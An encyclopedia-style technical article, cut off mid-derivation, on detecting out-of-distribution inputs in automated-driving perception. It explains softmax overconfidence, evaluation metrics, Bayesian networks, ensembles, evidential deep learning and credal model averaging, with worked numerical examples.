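# Epistemic uncertainty and credal methods for detecting out-of-distribution inputs in driving perception

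## What is an out-of-distribution input for a driving perception system?

Out-of-distribution detection is the task of recognising, while a machine-learning model is in use, inputs that differ from its training data. In automated driving, the model is usually a neural network that interprets camera images or point clouds from LiDAR, a sensor that measures distances with laser pulses. The network learns from a finite set of recordings, and vehicles keep encountering objects and conditions outside that set. Many detection methods estimate the network's epistemic uncertainty, which is uncertainty due to lack of knowledge, and flag the input when the estimate is high. Credal methods do this by replacing the single probability distribution that a classifier normally outputs with a set of distributions, and using the spread of the set to measure epistemic uncertainty.

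Perception is the stage between the sensors and the driving decisions. *What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes?* (Huang, Berrio and colleagues, 2025) reviews 40 vision tasks that belong to perception or depend on it. Object detection puts a box around each object and gives it a class; the three-dimensional version adds the object's position, size and heading. Semantic segmentation assigns a class to every pixel of an image or every point of a LiDAR scan. Trajectory prediction forecasts where other road users will move. Nearly all of this depends on class labels from a list that the developers fixed before training. Street-scene segmentation usually uses the 19 classes of the Cityscapes dataset. A wrong label can also cause errors in later tasks. If the detector labels a deer as a car, the trajectory predictor will forecast the motion of a car.

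### Why a classifier always picks a known class

The last layer of a classifier computes one raw number per class, the logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. For class $k$ with logit $z_k$,

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}.$$

The softmax denominator forces the class probabilities to add up to 100%. For example, a deer on the road might produce the logits 4, 1 and 0 in a classifier with the classes car, pedestrian and cyclist. The exponentials are 54.6, 2.7 and 1.0. Dividing each by their sum, 58.3, gives 93.6% car, 4.7% pedestrian and 1.7% cyclist, which leaves no probability for "none of these".

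Softmax also discards information, because it depends only on the differences between logits. Subtracting 10 from every logit gives −6, −9 and −10 but leaves the percentages unchanged. An object that matches all three classes badly, but the car class slightly less badly, can therefore receive the same 93.6% as an object that matches the car class well. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Automotive Perception* (Nitsch, Itkina and colleagues, 2020) also uses a deer to illustrate how a network trained only on road users can be wrong with high confidence.

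The exponential also magnifies small differences between logits. Raising the car logit from 4 to 5 increases the car probability to 97.6%. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) attribute much of the overconfidence they measured to the exponential's fast growth. When they fed random noise to a network that classifies handwritten digits, it gave its chosen digit an average probability of 91%.

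Adding a fourth class called "other" would not fully solve the problem, because that class needs training examples and nobody can collect a representative sample of everything that might lie on a road. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021), a survey of the field, reports that training on collected outliers can improve detection a great deal, but that the gain depends heavily on how those outliers relate to the ones that turn up later.

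### Cargo, snow and a distant figure

If a mattress falls off a trailer and lies in the lane, it fits none of the classifier's classes, so every label the classifier can give it is wrong. Researchers call this semantic shift, meaning that the world contains a class that the training data did not. *SegmentMeIfYouCan* (Chan, Lis and colleagues, 2021) presents a benchmark of real road images containing such objects, including stuffed toys, sleighs and tree stumps. It counts an object as an anomaly only if it fits none of the training classes, so a car in a novel colour does not qualify. Even this strict rule leaves doubtful cases, such as whether a rickshaw is a kind of car. Partly for that reason, the benchmark includes a separate task in which the detector has to find everything that lies on the road surface, known or unknown. Huang and colleagues raise a similar difficulty with a fallen tree,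 since vegetation is a familiar class and only the tree's position across the road is strange.

Smoke over a junction or heavy snow changes how a scene looks but not the list of classes. A pedestrian in a snowstorm is still a pedestrian, but looks unlike any pedestrian in a training set collected on dry summer days. This is called covariate shift. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) describes it as a change in $p(x)$, the distribution of inputs, while $p(y \mid x)$, the probability of each label given the input, stays the same. Its examples include a vision model trained on daytime images and used at night, a faulty camera that produces blurred images, and a car designed for American roads and imported to Britain.

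Under covariate shift a correct answer exists, so it can be reasonable to want the network to find it rather than reject the input. Yang and colleagues note that most of the field thinks models should generalise to new conditions and detectors should look for new classes. They allow exceptions for high-risk uses such as medical imaging, where rejecting every departure from the training data can be the right policy. Driving seems to require both approaches, because a vehicle has to keep working in light snow but should not drive on into smoke thick enough to hide a pedestrian. Benchmarks tend to leave out difficult cases. Chan and colleagues collected 85 extra images of night scenes and extreme weather such as snowstorms, but excluded them from their numerical experiments because the conditions differed too much. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) treats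 new conditions and new classes as two independent axes, and a road scene can be far from the training data on both, as when a mattress lies in the road during a snowstorm.

A distant figure a dozen pixels tall may be a pedestrian or a cyclist. If the training set contains thousands of such figures, about half of them pedestrians and half cyclists, the best available prediction is 50% for each, and another ten thousand examples from the same camera would only confirm it. This uncertainty is aleatoric, meaning that it comes from noise or ambiguity in the data and more training data would not remove it. The uncertainty about the mattress is epistemic, meaning that more data could in principle reduce it. No training example constrains the network's output for the mattress, and a second network trained from another random start might output something else. Training on labelled pictures of mattresses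 would resolve the uncertainty.

A single softmax output does not distinguish the two. If the model also assigns the mattress 50% pedestrian and 50% cyclist, its prediction is identical to the one for the distant figure, and so is any score computed from the prediction alone. The usual score is entropy, which measures how evenly a distribution spreads over the classes. Most methods for estimating epistemic uncertainty are designed to overcome this limitation.

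The boundary between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty is less firm than the definitions suggest. Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, call the split a modelling convention, because the same variability can count as either kind depending on the chosen class of models and input features. A telephoto camera would make the distant figure easy to identify, so the system could learn to resolve an ambiguity that no amount of data from the original camera could remove. Researchers also dispute whether high epistemic uncertainty can be equated with an unfamiliar input.

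### Unfamiliar is not the same as wrong

An input is in-distribution (ID) if it comes from the same probability distribution as the training data, and out-of-distribution (OOD) if it does not. This definition is hard to apply because only samples from the distribution are available. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) argue in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* that, for images, only the training data are unambiguously ID. Experimenters therefore assign the labels by convention, counting test images from the same dataset as the training images as ID and images from another collection as OOD. Nitsch and colleagues, for instance, used cut-out images of road users from the driving datasets KITTI and nuScenes as ID, and the test set of ImageNet, a general photograph collection, as OOD. As they acknowledge, ImageNet contains some cars. Much of its other content would seldom appear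 on a road.

Guérin and colleagues show how arbitrary the line between in-distribution and OOD inputs can be, though their evidence comes from image classification, not driving. They brightened the test images of CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, in three steps. The accuracy of a standard network fell from 93.7% to 80.4%, then 55.2%, then 37.9%. It is unclear at which step the images become OOD. A detector that rejected every image at the first step would discard correct predictions for about four in five of them.

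What an engineer usually wants to know is whether the network's output is wrong, and that is a different property. Guérin and colleagues define the scope of a model $f$ as the set of inputs on which it is correct,

$$D_f = \{x : f(x) = \Omega(x)\},$$

where $\Omega(x)$ is the true label. The scope and the in-distribution region overlap without coinciding. A slightly overexposed truck can be OOD and still get the label "truck", in which case an alarm costs availability for nothing. A perfectly ordinary ship can get the label "plane", and a flawless OOD detector would let that error through. For unknown objects the first kind of mismatch cannot occur, because no correct label is available. The second remains.

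They conclude that researchers should judge a runtime monitor by the errors it catches and stop asking what counts as OOD. That goal is hard to object to, but it provides less certainty than it seems to.

The scope is specific to one network and changes each time that network is retrained. A test also measures errors only on the images the testers collected, so someone still has to choose which strange inputs to include.

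Safety engineers also define an operational design domain, the set of conditions that developers designed the system to handle. Hodge and colleagues use traffic signs to show how this differs from the training distribution. For a car built for the European market, a Chinese sign lies outside the design domain. A rare European sign lies inside it but barely appears in the training data. The system may also make errors on a sign that does appear in the training data, because the training procedure failed to fit it. In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) assign a separate type of monitor to each of these problems and reserve the term OOD for inputs that are inside the design domain but outside the training distribution.

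### Scoring a detector

A detector gives each input a score and raises an alarm when the score exceeds a threshold. The table ranks ten invented inputs by such a score, three of them out-of-distribution (OOD) and seven in-distribution (ID).

| Rank | Input | Score | Truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | mattress in the lane | 0.92 | OOD |
| 2 | distant figure, pedestrian or cyclist | 0.85 | ID |
| 3 | deer | 0.74 | OOD |
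| 4 | cyclist half hidden by a van | 0.61 | ID |
| 5 | pedestrian at dusk | 0.55 | ID |
| 6 | overturned trailer | 0.48 | OOD |
| 7 | truck | 0.33 | ID |
| 8 | car | 0.21 | ID |
| 9 | pedestrian | 0.12 | ID |
| 10 | car | 0.05 | ID |

As the threshold moves down the table, the detector catches more of the OOD inputs but also wrongly flags more of the ID inputs. The receiver operating characteristic curve plots the share of OOD inputs caught against the share of ID inputs wrongly flagged, and AUROC is the area under it. Hendrycks and Gimpel more usefully interpret AUROC as the chance that a random positive (here an OOD input) scores higher than a random negative. The table contains 3 × 7 = 21 pairs of one OOD and one ID input. The mattress outranks all seven ID inputs, the deer six and the trailer four, so AUROC is 17/21, or 81%, compared with 50% for guessing.

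AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. The digit classifier had 91% confidence on noise, but its confidence on real digits was usually higher, so using low confidence as the warning sign still gave an AUROC of 90% in the same experiment.

AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, depends on precision, the share of flagged inputs that are OOD. When the threshold is lowered to the mattress's score, precision is 1/1; at the deer's score it is 2/3, and at the trailer's 3/6. Averaging these values, a common way to compute the area, gives 72%. FPR95 is the share of ID inputs wrongly flagged when the threshold is set to catch 95% of the OOD inputs. With only three OOD inputs, the threshold has to catch all of them, so it drops to the trailer's score of 0.48. Three of the seven ID inputs score above that, so FPR95 is 43%. Hodge and colleagues recommend that developers write their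 requirements for a detector this way, as a false positive rate at a stated true positive rate.

OOD inputs are rare on the road, which lowers AUPRC but doesn't change AUROC or FPR95. If each ID input in the table were replaced by a hundred copies, AUROC would stay at 81% and FPR95 at 43%, but catching the trailer would mean 300 false alarms, and AUPRC would fall to 34%. *Ensemble Distribution Distillation* (2019) warns that AUROC makes a detector look too good when OOD inputs are rare, and notes that random scores give an AUPRC equal to the share of positives. An AUPRC of 30% would therefore be chance level in the original table, but about a hundred times chance level in the obstacle images of Chan and colleagues, where obstacles make up about 0.3% of the evaluated pixels.

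Published FPR95 values also depend on which class is treated as positive. *An Effective Baseline for Robustness to Distributional Shift* (2021) treats OOD inputs as positive, as the calculation above does. *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017) treats ID inputs as positive, so its FPR95 is the share of OOD inputs that pass as normal when the detector accepts 95% of the ID inputs. Under that convention, the FPR95 for the table is 67%, because accepting all seven ID inputs means also accepting the deer and the trailer. AUROC is the same under both conventions.

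Segmentation scores usually count pixels, so large objects dominate them. Suppose an image shows a mattress of 20,000 pixels and a metal box of 200. A detector that marks the whole mattress but misses the box has found 99% of the anomalous pixels. *Open-World Panoptic Segmentation* (2024) therefore follows Chan and colleagues in adding scores based on connected regions, so that the box counts as much as the mattress.

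## How do ensembles and Bayesian networks measure what a model does not know?

A single softmax output cannot distinguish the mattress from the distant figure, but several networks can if their outputs are similar for the figure and different for the mattress. Bayesian neural networks, Monte Carlo dropout and deep ensembles all produce several predictions for each input and measure epistemic uncertainty by how much those predictions differ. Evidential deep learning aims to measure it with one network in a single pass.

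### Bayesian model averaging

A network's output depends on its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Ordinary training searches for one setting of the weights that fits the data well. Many other settings fit almost equally well, and a Bayesian neural network assigns a probability to each of them. The calculation starts from a prior $p(w)$, the probability of the weights $w$ before any data arrive, and updates it by Bayes' rule:

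$$p(w \mid D) = \frac{p(D \mid w)\,p(w)}{p(D)}.$$

Here $D$ is the training data, and the likelihood $p(D \mid w)$ measures how well a network with weights $w$ predicts the training labels. The left-hand side is the posterior, the probability of the weights given the data. To classify a new input $x$, Bayesian model averaging takes the predictions of all possible networks and weights each by its posterior probability:

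$$p(y \mid x, D) = \int p(y \mid x, w)\,p(w \mid D)\,dw.$$

Suppose there were only two candidate networks, A and B, with equal priors, and the training labels were four times as probable under A as under B. The posterior would be 80% for A and 20% for B. If A gave a new object a 90% probability of being a pedestrian and B gave it 20%, the averaged prediction would be 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.2, or 76%.

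A real network has millions of weights, so nobody can compute the integral exactly. Engineers instead draw a few settings of the weights from the posterior, run the input through the network once with each, and average the output probability vectors. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Set-based v.s. Distribution-based Representations of Epistemic Uncertainty*, point out that this average counts every vector equally, although the integral weights networks by their posterior probability. Equal weighting is legitimate because the sampling already favours the more probable settings.

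Sampling from the posterior is the hard part. Variational inference replaces the posterior with a simpler distribution, typically an independent bell curve for each weight, and adjusts the curves to match the posterior as closely as possible. This doubles the number of parameters, since each weight needs a mean and a width. Markov chain Monte Carlo methods move through the space of weights in steps, visiting settings in proportion to their posterior probability. They represent the posterior more accurately but require a great deal of computation. Gillis and Trappenberg report that when researchers ran a computationally intensive version as a reference, the approximations that needed less computation often differed from it substantially.

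As the training set grows, the posterior concentrates on fewer weight settings, so the sampled networks agree more closely and the epistemic uncertainty shrinks. It would vanish with unlimited data. Critics of evidential deep learning test whether its uncertainty estimates have this property.

### Monte Carlo dropout and deep ensembles

Dropout sets a random share of a network's hidden units to zero at each training step, which keeps the units from depending too heavily on one another. Engineers normally switch it off after training, but Gal and Ghahramani proposed in 2016 to leave it on. The same image then goes through the network several times, each time with different units set to zero, and the passes yield somewhat different probabilities. Gal and Ghahramani showed that this amounts to variational inference with an unusual approximate posterior, in which the only randomness is whether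 each unit is present.

Monte Carlo dropout is popular largely because it needs no extra training. But all the thinned networks share one set of weights, so their predictions are strongly correlated. Gillis and Trappenberg conclude that the method tends to underestimate epistemic uncertainty, particularly far from the training data. The dropout rate is also hard to choose because it controls both how strongly training is regularised and how large the estimated uncertainty is. An engineer who tunes it for accuracy also changes the uncertainty estimate.

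A deep ensemble, which Lakshminarayanan and colleagues introduced in 2017, is simpler still. Engineers train $M$ networks separately on the same data from different random starts and average their predictions. Five members is a common choice, and each additional member helps less. An ensemble needs $M$ times the training computation and storage of a single network. Each prediction also takes $M$ times the computation, which matters on a vehicle.

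In the benchmarks that Gillis and Trappenberg review, deep ensembles consistently beat approximate Bayesian networks at detecting OOD inputs. These benchmarks mostly compare image collections, such as CIFAR-10 and photographs of house numbers, so they provide little evidence about driving. The usual explanation for the ensembles' advantage, from Fort and colleagues, is that the training loss has many separate low regions as a function of the weights. Networks trained from different random starts settle in different regions and learn different solutions, whereas dropout and the common variational methods sample around a single solution.

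Results from BatchEnsemble support this account. It gives each member its own small modification of one shared set of weights, which adds almost no computation or memory. Zamyatin and colleagues found in 2026 that the members compute nearly identical functions and detect OOD inputs poorly. Having several sets of weights is therefore not enough if they all encode the same solution. Gillis and Trappenberg also cite evidence that the ensemble's lead narrows once engineers calibrate the individual members by adjusting their confidence to match their accuracy.

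Whether a deep ensemble is Bayesian is a matter of interpretation. Wilson and Izmailov describe it as approximate Bayesian model averaging over several low-loss regions, but the original procedure uses the networks that the training runs produce, without sampling from a posterior. The distinction has little practical effect on measuring uncertainty, because every method described so far yields a list of probability vectors for each input.

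### Splitting the uncertainty in two

The standard way to summarise such a list uses entropy. For a probability vector $p$ over $K$ classes,

$$H(p) = -\sum_{k=1}^{K} p_k \log_2 p_k .$$

Entropy is 0 bits if one class has all the probability, 1 bit for an even choice between two classes and 1.58 bits for an even choice among three. If the members output $p_1, \dots, p_M$ and their average is $\bar p$, the decomposition is

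$$\underbrace{H(\bar p)}_{\text{total}} \;=\; \underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} H(p_m)}_{\text{aleatoric}} \;+\; \underbrace{\Big[H(\bar p) - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} H(p_m)\Big]}_{\text{epistemic}} .$$

Total uncertainty is the entropy of the averaged prediction. Aleatoric uncertainty is the average entropy of the members' individual predictions. The difference between the two is the mutual information score, which estimates how much information the class label would give about which network is right. It is zero exactly when all members give the same probability vector.

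Suppose an ensemble of three networks classifies an unfamiliar object on the road as a pedestrian, a cyclist or debris, and each network outputs a vector of probabilities for these classes. The three vectors in this example come from *Credal Wrapper of Model Averaging for Uncertainty Estimation on Out-Of-Distribution Detection* (Wang, Cuzzolin and colleagues, 2024), where they represent conflicting weather forecasts.

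| | Pedestrian | Cyclist | Debris | Entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 1.37 |
| Member 2 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 1.16 |
| Member 3 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 1.16 |
| Average | 0.333 | 0.300 | 0.367 | 1.58 |

The total uncertainty is 1.58 bits, almost the maximum for three classes. The members' entropies average 1.23 bits, so the mutual information is 0.35 bits.

For the distant figure, all three members might output (0.5, 0.5, 0). The average is the same vector, so the total uncertainty is 1 bit. Each member's entropy is also 1 bit, so the epistemic part is 0. A detector that used total uncertainty would give the figure a fairly high score even though it is a familiar kind of input, while one that used mutual information would give it the lowest possible score.

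The score of 0.35 bits looks low for three networks that each favour a different class. If each had put all its probability on its favoured class, predicting (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), the score would have been 1.58 bits. Because each network spreads its probability across the classes, the formula assigns over three quarters of the total to aleatoric uncertainty. In 2023, Wimmer and colleagues criticised the decomposition because it can underestimate epistemic uncertainty when the members' predictions are spread out but clearly different.

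An alternative from Schweighofer and colleagues compares the members directly by averaging the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much one distribution differs from another, over all pairs of members. For the running example this gives 0.72 bits, about twice the mutual information score. The pairwise measure is never smaller than mutual information, but it has no upper limit. If one member gives a class almost zero probability and another gives it a much higher one, that pair alone can dominate the average. Gillis and Trappenberg argue that the best measure for detecting OOD inputs depends on the ensemble and the kind of shift.

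### Evidential deep learning

Running several networks for every camera frame is expensive, so researchers have looked for a single network that outputs its own uncertainty. Evidential deep learning, which Sensoy and colleagues introduced in 2018, trains the network to output a Dirichlet distribution. This is a probability distribution over probability vectors, and it takes the place of the ensemble's list. For $K$ classes it has $K$ positive parameters $\alpha_k$. In the original version the network computes a non-negative amount of evidence $e_k$ for each class, and

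$$\alpha_k = e_k + 1, \qquad S = \sum_k \alpha_k, \qquad \hat p_k = \frac{\alpha_k}{S}, \qquad u = \frac{K}{S}.$$

The relative sizes of the parameters determine the predicted probabilities $\hat p_k$, and the sum of the parameters, $S$, determines how tightly the distribution concentrates around that prediction. The vacuity $u$ serves as the measure of epistemic uncertainty. With three classes and no evidence, the parameters are (1, 1, 1), the prediction is 33% for each class, and the vacuity is 1. With 99 units of evidence for every class, the parameters are (100, 100, 100) and the predictions stay the same, but the vacuity is only 0.01.

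An ordinary softmax output cannot represent that difference. Some evidential networks use the exponentials of the logits as the $\alpha_k$, so $S$ is the denominator of the softmax formula. Subtracting 10 from each of the deer's logits (4, 1 and 0) left its softmax percentages unchanged, but in these networks it would cut $S$ from 58.3 to 0.003.

A common form of the training loss has two terms:

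$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi \sim \mathrm{Dir}(\alpha(x))}\big[-\log \pi_y\big] \;+\; \lambda\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\mathrm{Dir}(\alpha(x)) \,\|\, \mathrm{Dir}(1,\dots,1)\big).$$

The first term is small when probability vectors $\pi$ drawn from the Dirichlet give the true label $y$ a high probability. The second penalises the network for moving away from the no-evidence state, and the engineer chooses its strength $\lambda$. The choice of $\lambda$ turns out to matter more than the data. In Shen, Ryu and colleagues (2024), in *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?*, a proof shows that with unlimited data and a sufficiently flexible network, the minimum of this loss lies at

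$$\alpha_k = 1 + \frac{p(k \mid x)}{\lambda}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad u = \frac{K}{K + 1/\lambda}.$$

The result does not depend on the size of the training set. For three classes and $\lambda = 0.01$, the vacuity on familiar inputs is 3/103, or 0.03; for $\lambda = 0.1$ it is 3/13, or 0.23. A monitor with its alarm threshold at 0.1 would accept every familiar input in the first case and reject every one in the second. Shen and colleagues also tested the prediction on real images. As they trained evidential networks on more data, test accuracy rose, but the average epistemic uncertainty on the test images stayed almost constant.

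In *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?*, Jürgens, Meinert and colleagues (2024) considered how much an ordinary network's predictions for an input would vary if the training set were collected again many times and the network retrained on each version. They defined an evidential network as faithful if it reproduces that variation. They tested this in a simulation with two classes and a single input feature, resampling the training data 100 times to obtain the reference. Without the penalty term, the evidential network's distribution collapsed almost to a point. With the penalty, it widened, but its width still differed considerably from the reference, especially where there were no training data.

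Their theory explains the role of $\lambda$. Without a penalty, the loss above reaches its minimum when the distribution is a single point, which would mean no epistemic uncertainty. Some other evidential methods apply the loss to the averaged prediction, and then (1, 1, 1) and (100, 100, 100) fit the data equally well. The penalty resolves both problems by fixing the total amount of uncertainty the network distributes over its training points, which Jürgens and colleagues call an uncertainty budget.

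Evidential networks nevertheless do well on many OOD benchmarks. A detector only has to rank unfamiliar inputs above familiar ones, and a score can do that without a meaningful scale. Shen and colleagues show that evidential networks are trained much like energy-based OOD detectors, which use the logarithm of the softmax denominator as their score. In their tests with CIFAR-10 as the familiar data and four other image sets as OOD, lowering $\lambda$ always improved detection. As a remedy, they train several networks on random subsets of the data, then train one evidential network to reproduce the spread of their predictions. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, this method came close to the best of the evidential methods compared, and its uncertainty did fall as data increased.

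Two preprints from 2026 respond by giving evidential learning a firmer theoretical basis, though both accept the main criticism. In *Generalized Evidential Deep Learning*, Liu, Gao and colleagues (2026) interpret the evidence as imaginary observations that update a prior over class probabilities. On their reading, vacuity measures uncertainty about the class probabilities with the weights held fixed, not uncertainty about the weights, so it need not vanish as data accumulate. This removes the contradiction, but it also means that vacuity does not measure how much more data would help.

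Carlotti, Gligić and Farahi (2026), in *Density-Informed Pseudo-Counts for Calibrated Evidential Deep Learning*, prove that evidential training is a form of variational inference, and confirm that $1/\lambda$ fixes the vacuity even on a finite training set if the network fits it perfectly. They propose to replace the constant by an estimate of how many training examples lie near the input,

$$\alpha_k = 1 + n\,\hat p(x)\,\hat p(k \mid x),$$

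where $n$ is the size of the training set and $\hat p(x)$ the estimated density of training inputs around $x$. Evidence then grows with the data and fades away from them, as epistemic uncertainty requires. The difficulty moves to estimating the density. Shen and colleagues found that earlier evidential methods built on density models could perform poorly even with inputs of moderate dimension, and a camera image has millions of pixel values.

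Evidential networks also have a training fault. *Generalized Regularized Evidential Deep Learning Models* (2025) reports that their gradients vanish where the evidence is zero, so they cannot learn from the examples most needed for training. Other methods can also give unfaithful estimates. *On the Calibration of Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) tests whether epistemic uncertainty falls as the training set grows in deep ensembles, Monte Carlo dropout and evidential learning, and proposes a modified deep ensemble to restore that property. According to *An Epistemic Position-Based Click Model* (2026), Meinert and colleagues recommend treating evidential learning as a useful heuristic. That seems fair for ranking inputs, but it gives little support for interpreting a vacuity of 0.03 as a quantity.

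### Too few members, and one average

In the credal wrapper paper, Wang and colleagues raise two objections to averaging predictions, which apply to both Bayesian networks and deep ensembles. The first is that the average over every plausible network is approximated from very few samples. Most papers use at most five, to limit computation and memory. Suppose that one in five of the networks drawn from the posterior would recognise an object as debris. Five independent draws would include none of these networks 33% of the time, compared with about 1% for twenty draws. The mutual information score of an ensemble with $M$ members also cannot exceed $\log_2 M$, so five members limit it to 2.32 bits, although the 19 Cityscapes classes would allow 4.25.

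The second complaint is that the average can be confidently wrong when the members conflict and only a minority is right. If four members give an object the probabilities (0.95, 0.05, 0) and a fifth gives it (0.1, 0, 0.9), the average is 78% pedestrian and 18% debris. If the object is debris, the fifth member was right, but the average hardly reflects its prediction. The total uncertainty is 0.91 bits, less than for the distant figure. But the mutual information is 0.59 bits, well above the figure's zero, so a detector that uses it could still raise an alarm.

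Even then, the score does not show which classes the members disagree about. In the running example, one member assigns "pedestrian" a probability of 0.1 and another assigns it 0.7. Averaging across the members gives a single probability of 0.333, and the mutual information would still be 0.35 bits if they had disagreed in the same way about debris instead of pedestrians.

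## What is a credal set, and how does credal model averaging work?

A credal set is a set of probability distributions over the classes, all of which count as compatible with the evidence. It preserves the disagreement between networks that averaging removes. For the unfamiliar object in the running example, it can contain one distribution that gives "pedestrian" a probability of 0.1 and another that gives it 0.7.

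### Lower and upper probabilities

The term "credal set" comes from the philosopher Isaac Levi, who set out the theory in *The Enterprise of Knowledge* (1980). According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Imprecise Probabilities*, Levi required a credal set to contain at least one distribution and to be convex, meaning that if it contains $p$ and $q$, it also contains every mixture $\lambda p + (1-\lambda) q$ with $\lambda$ between 0 and 1. Given new evidence, a person updates each distribution in the set separately by Bayes' rule. The encyclopedia's *Imprecise Probabilities* entry compares the set to a committee in which each distribution is one member's opinion.

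Levi wanted credal sets to be convex because he regarded mixtures of rival opinions as possible compromises, and thought that someone who suspends judgement should not rule any of them out. But a mixture can make two events dependent even when both opinions treat them as independent. Suppose two engineers agree that a camera and a LiDAR miss dark objects independently, but one puts each sensor's miss rate at 10% and the other at 50%. Under an equal mixture of their opinions, each sensor has a 30% chance of missing a dark object, and the chance that both miss it is 13%, rather than the 9% that independence would require.

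A credal set $\mathcal{P}$ gives every event $A$ a lower and an upper probability:

$$\underline{P}(A) = \min_{p \in \mathcal{P}} p(A), \qquad \overline{P}(A) = \max_{p \in \mathcal{P}} p(A) = 1 - \underline{P}(\text{not } A).$$

For example, the credal set can consist of the three networks' predictions and all their mixtures. The networks assign "debris" probabilities of 0.2, 0.7 and 0.2, so its lower probability is 0.2 and its upper probability is 0.7. The other two classes, pedestrian and cyclist, are both road users, so the lower probability that the object is a road user is 1 − 0.7 = 0.3 and the upper probability is 1 − 0.2 = 0.8.

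Peter Walley's *Statistical Reasoning with Imprecise Probabilities* (1991) explains these bounds through betting. The lower probability of an event is the highest price someone would pay for a ticket worth 1 if the event happens, and the upper probability is the lowest price at which they would sell it. They decline to trade at prices between the two, and the less they know, the wider that gap is.

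### Ignorance and indifference

A uniform distribution leaves no gap between the buying and selling prices. Someone who assigns one third to each of three classes will buy a ticket on "debris" at any price below one third and sell one at any price above it. This is reasonable for someone who knows the classes are equally common, but it seems too definite for someone who knows nothing about them.

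The uniform distribution also depends on how the classes are divided. With the classes pedestrian, cyclist and debris, it gives a probability of 2/3 that the object is a road user (a pedestrian or cyclist). If the developers split debris into cardboard, metal and wood, there are five classes, and that probability falls to 2/5 although nobody has learned anything about the object. The set of all possible distributions avoids this problem because it gives "road user" a lower probability of 0 and an upper probability of 1 with either list of classes.

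The philosophers Peter Gärdenfors and Nils-Eric Sahlin illustrated the difference with three tennis matches, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy retells. In the first match, you know that the players are evenly matched. In the second, you have never heard of either player. In the third, you know that one player is far better but not which one. In all three matches, a single probability that the first server wins would be 0.5. A credal set might give an interval from 0.45 to 0.55 for the first match and from 0 to 1 for the second. For the third, the plausible probabilities are near 0 and near 1, but a credal set is convex, so it also includes every value in between, even the 0.5 that you know is wrong. A credal set can therefore separate ignorance from indifference, but it does not represent every state of knowledge.

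Total ignorance is only useful as a starting point if data can reduce it. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2019), a survey, describes the standard approach, which is to replace the single prior of Bayesian inference by a set of priors and to update each one, giving a set of posteriors. One of its examples is the imprecise Dirichlet model. This uses every Dirichlet prior of a fixed strength $s$, whatever share $t_k$ of that strength the prior gives to class $k$. After $n$ observations, $n_k$ of them in class $k$, such a prior leads to the probability

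$$\frac{n_k + s\,t_k}{n + s}, \qquad 0 < t_k < 1.$$

Before any observations, the probability that an object is a pedestrian can be anything from 0 to 1. With $s = 2$, observing three pedestrians among four objects narrows the interval to between 0.50 and 0.83, and observing 300 among 400 narrows it to between 0.746 and 0.751.

### Varying the prior over models

Corani and Zaffalon (2008), in *Credal Model Averaging*, applied this approach to the choice between models. Bayesian model averaging needs a prior probability for each candidate model, and these are usually set equal. They argued that any single choice of prior is partly arbitrary and, with little data, can determine which class gets the highest probability, so they replaced the single prior with a credal set of priors.

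The earlier example with two candidate networks shows the effect. The training labels were four times as probable under A as under B, and equal priors turned A's 90% and B's 20% for "pedestrian" into an average of 76%. If $\pi$ is the prior probability of A, its posterior probability is

$$\frac{4\pi}{4\pi + (1 - \pi)}.$$

As $\pi$ goes from 0.05 to 0.95, this posterior rises from 17% to 99%, and the probability of a pedestrian rises from 32% to 89%. The most probable answer changes within that range, so the 76% depended on treating the networks equally. Five times as much training data of the same kind would raise the ratio from 4 to $4^5$, or 1,024. The probability of a pedestrian would then range from 89% to 90%, and every prior in the set would give the same most probable answer.

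Letting $\pi$ range from 0 to 1 would be more consistent with complete ignorance, but it prevents learning. A prior of exactly 0 for A stays at 0 however strong the evidence, so the interval would always remain at 20% to 90%. Corani and Zaffalon therefore excluded a margin $\epsilon$ at each end and set it to 0.00001, without tuning it. Corani and Mignatti (2014), in *Credal Model Averaging for classification*, used 0.05, because very small margins can produce wide intervals even if the prediction barely changes over most of the range. In the two-network example, with a margin of 0.05, twice the original data would be enough for every prior to make "pedestrian" the most probable answer, whereas a margin of 0.00001 would require slightly more than eight times the original data.

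The models in the 2008 paper are naive Bayes classifiers, not neural networks. They treat the input features as independent of one another once the class is known. Each feature is either linked to the class or ignored, so $N$ features give $2^N$ candidate models. A prior over these models assigns each feature $i$ a probability $p_i$ of being linked to the class. The usual equal prior sets every $p_i$ to 0.5, but Corani and Zaffalon let each one vary between $\epsilon$ and $1 - \epsilon$.

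### Returning several classes

The posteriors in a set may disagree about which class is most probable. Corani and Zaffalon use Walley's rule that one class dominates another if it is more probable under every posterior in the set. The classifier returns every class that no other class dominates. If one class dominates all the others, the classifier returns only that class. Ordinary Bayesian averaging would return the same class, because the equal prior it uses is in the set of priors.

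Checking dominance over infinitely many priors sounds expensive, but for naive Bayes it is easy. To test whether class 1 dominates class 2, the algorithm looks for the prior that makes the ratio of their probabilities as small as possible. The ratio is a constant times one factor for each feature,

$$\frac{(1-p_i)\,a_i + p_i\,b_i}{(1-p_i)\,a_i + p_i\,b_i'}.$$

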